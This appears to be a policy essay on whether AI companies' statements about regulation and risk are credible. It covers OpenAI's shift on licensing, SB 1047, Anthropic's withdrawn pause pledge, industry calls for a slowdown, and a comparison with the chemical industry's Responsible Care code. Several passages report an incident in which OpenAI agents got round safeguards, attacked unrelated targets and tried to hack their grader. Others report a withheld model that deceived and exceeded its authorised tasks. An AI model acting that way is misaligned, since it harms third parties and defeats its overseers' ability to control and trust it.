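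Anthropic also reversed its position on SB 1047, but outsiders could check the reason because the company had said in advance which changes to the bill would lead it to do so. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to act mainly after a company had caused harm and to drop a proposed new state agency. Legislators made many of the changes. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Critics can still object that a company known for warning about catastrophe used its influence to weaken a safety bill.

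Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, because the companies could be liable for what other people did with them. Neither company had asked Congress for a licensing agency, so they weren't contradicting themselves as plainly as OpenAI was.

The companies' opposition did not persuade the legislature. About a week after OpenAI's letter, the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, as Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom then vetoed it. In the 2025 hearing, Cruz wrongly said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", and none of the four executives present corrected him.

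A narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, as Wiener's office explained in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature voted. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would prefer federal rules, but they reached different conclusions about what to do while there were none. Anthropic argued that AI development would continue whether or not Congress had agreed on any.

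### Overriding state laws

OpenAI has fairly consistently wanted pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked that developers working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules on powerful models. Two months later Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad". When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me".

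OpenAI has changed what it asks of the federal government. In 2023 Altman wanted Congress to create an agency with the power to shut a developer down. In 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for exemption from state AI laws. If Congress had accepted, developers would have had fewer legal duties than under state law alone. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

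### Money for candidates

People connected with the developers then began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the state's AI safety law. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own committees backing candidates for state office.

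On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These donations are better evidence of what the donors want than testimony is, because testimony costs nothing. Anthropic's gift makes its support for regulation more believable, although the rules it favours might also burden its rivals. Brockman's donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because he gave as an individual. Still, voters who heard Altman ask for a regulatory agency in 2023 could reasonably be surprised that OpenAI's president is funding a campaign against the author of a safety law.

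### Did Altman mean it in 2023?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of OpenAI, testified beside Altman in 2023 and also asked for a licensing agency. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) accused Altman of "telling people what they want to hear" and wrote that he had believed Altman at the time "but I probably shouldn't have". He also pointed out that Altman had told senators he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run.

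Marcus's essay is a rare case of a listener saying in print that the reversal had lowered a speaker's credibility. It does not establish that Altman was insincere in 2023. The main evidence of insincerity is OpenAI's European lobbying, which is compatible with what he told the Senate. Altman asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source developers, and the first models to need a licence would have been those of OpenAI and its largest rivals. This weakens some critics' suspicion that he wanted a licensing agency to protect OpenAI from new competitors. The better argument for insincerity is that he risked little by proposing the agency, since Congress was unlikely to act on it soon. The federal bills OpenAI later endorsed did not include the proposal.

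Altman's explanation is that he changed his mind. He told Schatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of regulation going too far. His one concrete example was that OpenAI often has to launch products later in Europe than elsewhere. That is a real drawback, but it concerns consumer products and has little bearing on whether a government should check a model that could help to make a weapon. He also never mentioned that he used to hold the opposite view. In his opening remarks he recalled testifying two years earlier, when ChatGPT was "a curiosity", but he didn't mention what he had proposed then. Someone who has honestly changed his mind usually persuades others more easily if he says so and explains which of his earlier reasons was mistaken.

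Politics had changed too. At the 2023 hearing, four senators, including the Republican Graham and the Democrat Richard Durbin, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By 2025 Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz was comparing government guidance on AI to something out of Orwell. OpenAI's statements shifted in the same direction. In August 2024, under Biden, the company endorsed a bill to support the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked Altman and three other witnesses whether America needed NIST to set standards. The other three said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." His answer is not perfectly comparable with the 2024 endorsement, because Cantwell was thinking partly of technical standards like those behind the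 internet.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also called for a licensing agency in May 2023, nine days after Altman did. In 2025 Smith sat beside Altman and warned Cruz that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Both men were probably responding to a new government, though they may have reached the same conclusion independently. Altman's later conduct also fits the first explanation. He backed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, when public alarm about AI was rising, although the models had also become more dangerous by then.

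The remaining possibility is that OpenAI supports regulation in general but opposes each serious attempt at it. This fits its record on SB 1047 and prior approval well. It is not quite true of Europe, where OpenAI accepted the duties on foundation models and in July 2025 agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign. By then the AI Act was already law, so companies that didn't sign the code still had to show compliance in some other way.

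Politics and a general dislike of binding rules together explain the record better than insincerity or a change of mind alone. They also explain why Altman could truthfully tell both committees that he favoured some regulation. Listeners can learn little from that statement, because he would probably make it under any government. They would learn much more if he supported a particular bill that would restrict OpenAI.

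### How lawmakers reacted

The reversal seems to have done Altman little harm at the hearing where he made it. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential" and contrasted this with the grilling other technology executives have received. No senator asked what had become of the licensing agency. Tim Sheehy said he slept better knowing the witnesses were "behind the wheel", and John Fetterman introduced Altman as a leading expert.

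Part of the explanation for Altman's friendly reception is that he was speaking to a different committee. Amy Klobuchar was one of the few senators who questioned him at both hearings, and she used her time in 2025 on other subjects. Many of the other senators already agreed with him. Cruz complained in his opening statement that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules. To a listener with that view, a company that drops its support for such rules is correcting a mistake. The reception is therefore good evidence that Altman suffered no immediate political harm, but senators could like his conclusion without trusting him, so it is poor evidence of trust.

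Two Democrats were more sceptical. Schatz pressed Altman on whether companies could regulate themselves. Edward Markey said he was "very deeply worried" by Altman's recent view that government should respond to privacy problems as they emerge rather than regulate in advance. Markey argued that biased algorithms were already harming people. He did not accuse Altman of another reversal, although Altman had told Ossoff in 2023 that a national privacy law would "be good".

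A similar pattern appears in California. In August 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter that she rarely wrote to the state legislature but felt obliged to comment on SB 1047 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi then also opposed it. Both letters came before OpenAI's, and OpenAI cited them to support its own position. Because these politicians had reached OpenAI's conclusion without its letter, their agreement doesn't show whether they found the company believable.

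Officials who want stricter rules discount what OpenAI tells them, but they give reasons other than its reversal on regulation. When the company announced a ballot initiative on chatbots and children, the state senator Steve Padilla said in *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections* that it was "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" and would make his existing law very hard to strengthen. A lawmaker can therefore treat even a developer's request for regulation as an attempt to avoid it. A reversal might be expected to produce such suspicion, but Padilla based his on the text of the initiative, not on Altman's testimony.

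In 2026 Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked the leading developers to agree to slow down until safety research catches up. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they wanted the agreement independently verified, so they were not prepared to rely on the companies' word. But they gave as their reason the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards. None of these officials cited the change between 2023 and 2025 as a reason to ignore the industry's advice.

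## Warning of catastrophe while building the technology

By autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers were asking governments to slow them down, while their companies kept training more powerful models. Anthropic is the best example of this conflict because it presents itself as the cautious developer and once promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and its chief executive has explained at length why the company builds technology he fears.

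### Why Anthropic says it has to build

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it, so a careful company can reduce them by building AI itself. His argument has three premises: powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, the world is safer if cautious developers lead, and nobody can lead without building.

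Amodei argues that powerful AI is coming anyway because other companies can also build it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would carry on. But Anthropic also affects how soon the technology arrives. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that reasoning, a company that speeds up the technology's arrival does some harm even if others would have built it anyway.

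Amodei wants cautious developers in front because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practice to compete for staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in that practice. Better evidence than this anecdote comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, which counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published first, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

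Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and drawing its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, raising other companies to those standards does not make up for speeding their progress towards superintelligence.

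The premise that leading requires building is partly a claim about research. In 2023 Anthropic called work with frontier models, the most capable of their time, "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce risk. Amodei now says that earlier models were too weak to be worth slowing down for, and that studying them to solve today's problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, researchers need access to a powerful model, but their company doesn't have to be the first to train one. Amodei accepts that the race to the top also works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead. Such a company would have less money and influence, but it could do much of the same research.

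In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley used numbers to make the case for building. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But this comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on other developers. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of winning, and its competing makes all the developers hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d* percentage points whoever wins. The chance is then 70 − *d* percent if Anthropic competes and 60 percent if it stops, so it should compete only if *d* is less than 10. Nobody knows what *d* is, and a company with a large financial interest in competing is likely to underestimate it.

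The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to leave time for negotiation, and to resume only if China is determined to race.

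Someone who accepts all three premises can warn about AI and build it without contradiction. A critic who rejects one of them has reason to think Anthropic is wrong, but not yet that it is lying.

### The promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic could also cite a promise from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to pause the training of more capable models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not provide the safeguards that its models' abilities required. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each level required stronger safeguards. Models at level 2, such as the Claude of the time, showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as something like thousands of deaths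 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part. The May 2025 version of the policy still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

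Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares the two texts.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | Whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards | No unconditional promise, but some commitments apply if it is confident that rivals are doing the same |
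| Whether rivals' dangerous models matter | They do not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk | They do, because what counts is the total risk from all developers |
| Status of the most demanding safeguards | Conditions for training and releasing a model | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for improving its own safeguards | Commitments | Public goals, "not hard commitments" |
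| Reports on its models | A description of each significant new model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, some with outside review |

Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world more dangerous. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought everyone should take, and wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

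This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It had rivals then too, and it had expressly refused to treat the danger from their models as an excuse for the danger from its own. No particular event forced the change, since Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But it had predicted in 2023 that the old conditions would be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. People learn something from a promise to pause only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its interests, and Anthropic withdrew this promise before that happened.

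In Anthropic's favour, it had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It also announced the change and gave its reasons, so people who read the policy were not misled. Even so, the change is a reversal in the company's own interest, and it should make people give less weight to Anthropic's other promises about what it will do under pressure. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's beliefs, which only Anthropic can report, while the old policy defined at least some of the conditions for stopping.

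### The calls for a slowdown

As Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it began to argue that everyone should slow down. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On 4 June the company warned in a report that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years, and it asked the leading developers to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

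Anthropic did not offer to pause first. Quartz (2026) reported the company's argument that a pause by a single developer would only change who led, and that a credible pause would need several leading developers in different countries, each able to check on the others. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so the company was already some way into the process it was warning about.

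In late July, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief saw some merit in this objection (*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

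On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown in his own name, for two reasons. AI's ability to help build better AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with China.

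Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it took all four companies nine hours to agree.

Amodei handled his change of position better than Altman handled his on licensing. He said he used to think a slowdown made little sense, and named two developments before the essay that had changed his mind. Outsiders had also heard about the Hugging Face incident from people other than Amodei.

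The endorsements prove little about the developers' sincerity. Axios compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer everyone to slow down. An executive in that position can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everybody and still refuse to stop alone, but an insincere executive would ask for the same rule if he were confident that it was not coming. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on 2 December that, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House.

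The executives made further proposals on 30 November. Amodei outlined a possible federal law that would let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Brockman has also used his own money to help fund a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, whereas the proposal cost him nothing. He can hold both positions if he wants only federal rules.

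### What the companies and their staff gave up

In a few cases, developers have backed their warnings with actions that set back their own work. Along with his November proposals, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

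Anthropic's delay of its big training run probably has little effect on the technology. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its methods can keep improving during the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

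These figures measure how much time the world gains, not whether Anthropic is sincere. A company could prove its sincerity with a large sacrifice that did no good. Credibility depends on how much Anthropic lost by delaying and whether an insincere company would have accepted that loss. If Anthropic's lead over the next company is three months, six weeks is half of that lead. But Anthropic could keep using its computers during the delay, so it might lose much less. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished one group of models and was moving on to the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is a fair point but depends on someone being willing to take the risk.

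Anthropic delayed training because its safeguards did not meet the standard it had set, much as its 2023 policy would have required. The company no longer promises to do this and instead decides each time, so listeners can't count on it to make the same choice when a rival is about to overtake it.

The independent evaluators could settle whether the delay was real. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and one of their tasks is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Letting them in is itself a fairly credible sign of good faith, since people who can see a company's internal work may find things that embarrass it. It also makes the company's other claims easier to check. A statement from the evaluators that Anthropic had changed its training schedule would be stronger evidence than several essays by Amodei.

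Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The *Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and continued to release other models in the meantime, so the direct cost was probably a few weeks of sales.

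Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but they could not repeat the tests without access to the model. Jain's explanation is believable mainly because it is an admission against interest. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before profit, because a company that cared only about money might well have made the same decision. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have cost OpenAI far more than a month of sales.

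Some employees have quit. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

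People who resign lose a salary and often some shares, and they no longer have a product to sell, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing. They have also seen things that outsiders have not. But those who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than the thousands who stay, so a handful of departures cannot show what most employees think. VandeHei and Allen mention a broader report by their colleague Madison Mills, who found that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Signing the July statement was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, because Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their boss.

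| Act | Cost to those who did it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Executives endorse a slowdown | Almost nothing unless governments act | That they said it |
| Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | Less secrecy and a risk of embarrassment | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At most, six weeks of a lead of a few months | Very little without the evaluators |
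| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably a few weeks of sales | That the model did not appear, but not how it behaved |
| Employees resign | A salary and often shares | That they left, and the reasons they gave |

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That conclusion fits the evidence better than either the company's account of itself or the claim that its concern for safety is only for show.

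### Two opposite criticisms

On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the AI companies were begging, more loudly than before, for somebody to stop them, and concluded, "Maybe we should believe them." The same day, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted four sentences of their column but added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position".

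David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, makes the second argument in more detail. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry rather than the public. He argued that risk assessments and audits cost a small company about as much as a large one, so the leading developers can afford them but start-ups with many small custom models cannot. He had already said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

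Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, and any law that loosely defines the models it covers could have the effect he describes. But his argument does not fit the whole plan, because the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to companies whose new models are much more capable than the last, which means the leading companies. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with a federal law should not protect developers from lawsuits. A company trying to write rules for its own benefit would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Even if Anthropic would gain from the plan, the danger could still be real.

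A related charge is that the warnings are advertising, because a model that could take over the internet sounds like a model worth paying for. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, and they have some reason to, since Anthropic published its June report just after filing to sell shares. But the most useful advertisement would stress how powerful the product is and leave out how badly it behaves. Amodei and OpenAI both made admissions that don't help sales. Amodei told readers that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, and OpenAI disclosed that its own model had failed its tests.

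Other critics take the danger seriously and conclude that Anthropic is reckless. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) similarly argues that the company talks piously about preventing an apocalypse while bringing one closer.

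The people who signed disagree about nearly everything else. Nate Soares thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. The statement is worded broadly enough for both to sign. It says Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is close to Sacks's complaint. But the Center for AI Safety's own announcement, as summarised in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories also say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, which does not describe the February change well, since the company explained it at the start of the new policy.

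The strongest charge comes from the Center for AI Safety, which says that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages. If so, Anthropic has told both audiences that AI will soon do much of the work of building better AI, and its messages conflict only on whether they should be alarmed or pleased. The pitch to investors makes the prediction more believable, because securities law punishes companies that mislead them, but it makes Anthropic's reluctance to build such systems less believable.

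A third group of critics accepts that regulation is necessary but does not want the developers to design it. These critics can find a developer's warning credible without trusting its policy advice. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed it proposed to help set, and argued that people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) took a similar view of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

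It is hard to say how much credibility Anthropic lost. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, but many of them were already critics of the company or the whole industry. Investors still paid more than $81 billion for shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. They may have believed in Anthropic's caution, ignored its warnings, or just expected to make money. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers losing patience with AI leaders and coming to see them as a political liability, but lawmakers can be irritated by a warning and still believe it.

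### Why the conflict cannot settle the argument

The fact that Anthropic warns about AI while building it gives an observer almost no help in deciding which of three kinds of company it is. A company that had invented the danger would behave in much the same way as a reckless company that faced a real danger or a careful company that accepted Amodei's three premises. Critics can therefore treat the contradiction as confirmation of what they already believed. Those who thought the danger was imaginary see a sales pitch, and those who thought it was real see recklessness.

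A developer's conduct is also weaker evidence of its beliefs than the conduct of Aikin's smoking father is of his, because a developer that fears AI has little reason to stop building it if it thinks others would continue. Its leaders may also want to get rich even though AI frightens them.

Evidence about AI systems themselves is more useful. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Cryptographers can check such an attack without trusting Anthropic, so it is good evidence that the models have abilities with serious consequences, though not that they would use those abilities against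 anyone's wishes.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence on that second point, because the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The evaluator METR investigated it, and the attacked company does not have to rely on OpenAI to know that it happened. Amodei's forecast can also be tested. If no group of AI agents is capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, he will have been wrong about how quickly the danger would arrive, whatever his motives were. The test is imperfect because better safeguards might prevent an attack that would otherwise have been possible.

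None of this would show whether Anthropic is reckless. To judge that, outsiders need to compare its safeguards with the risks of the models it is training, and most of the information is inside the company. The outside reviews of its risk reports could help, and so could the embedded evaluators if they are free to publish unwelcome findings. Both depend on access that Anthropic grants voluntarily and could withdraw, as it withdrew its promise to pause.

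## Promises without enforcement in the chemical and AI industries

In 1989, a group of American chemical makers jointly made a safety promise. Nobody else could enforce it, and the same is true of Anthropic's later promise. The government already kept a public register of chemical makers' pollution, so researchers could later check whether the companies that made the promise behaved better than those that did not.

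### What the chemical companies promised

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies. The share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct named Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it.

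Members accepted ten general principles and more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The code required companies to follow these practices but set no performance targets. For example, it called for "ongoing" reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

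Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

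The association became somewhat stricter during the 1990s, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. At first only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. From 1996 a committee of the board learned which companies were lagging, and some of those companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. Members could also invite outside reviewers, and about half had done so by mid-2000. But the reviewers checked only whether a company had things such as a written plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked, and the company decided who could read their report.

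### What happened to pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release each year. King and Lenox used its entries from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual releases. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and measured how much the firm improved from year to year.

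Members polluted more than comparable firms when the code began. King and Lenox used two statistical models to test whether members were catching up. The first compares members with non-members, allowing for differences in size, starting pollution, how well known the firm was and how much of its business was in chemicals. In this model, members improved more slowly than non-members. But members may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as having older equipment.

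The second model deals with that problem by comparing each firm only with itself at other times, which removes any lasting differences between firms. But its estimate of the code's effect depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The estimated effect on firms was again negative, and slightly larger, but so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. King and Lenox therefore conclude with some confidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but are much less sure that membership slowed it down.

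Over the same ten years, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half, but the code probably wasn't the reason. After 1990, non-members began improving faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. A member could truthfully have announced large reductions since adopting the code, and most readers without this comparison would have given the code the credit.

### Allowing for who chose to join

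Firms chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. The code would look less effective than it was if firms that found pollution hard to cut joined to protect their reputations, and more effective if firms that already planned to cut pollution joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too, although nothing has changed there. If the code works, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. They also used the fact that some firms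 had belonged to the trade association before the code existed and had to accept it to keep the association's other benefits, such as lobbying.

The method fails if the outside reason affects the plant directly, for instance if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. Statistical tests gave no sign of this problem, though they cannot rule it out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They measured pollution intensity as toxic air pollution per employee because the register does not record how much each plant produces. On average, they found no reduction at members' plants relative to comparable plants. The likely range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the code might have reduced pollution intensity slightly, but a large reduction is very unlikely. When they allowed the effect to change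 over time, members' pollution intensity was 7 to 9% higher than that of comparable plants in some periods, though these increases are statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. The earlier version put the increase in intensity at 7 to 9%, and such a large change between versions makes the exact size unreliable. But neither version found an average reduction, and neither did King and Lenox.

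All this research relies on emissions figures that companies reported to the register. If members reported more carefully than other firms, they would look dirtier by comparison than they were. The code may also have pushed non-members to improve, which would hide some of its benefit.

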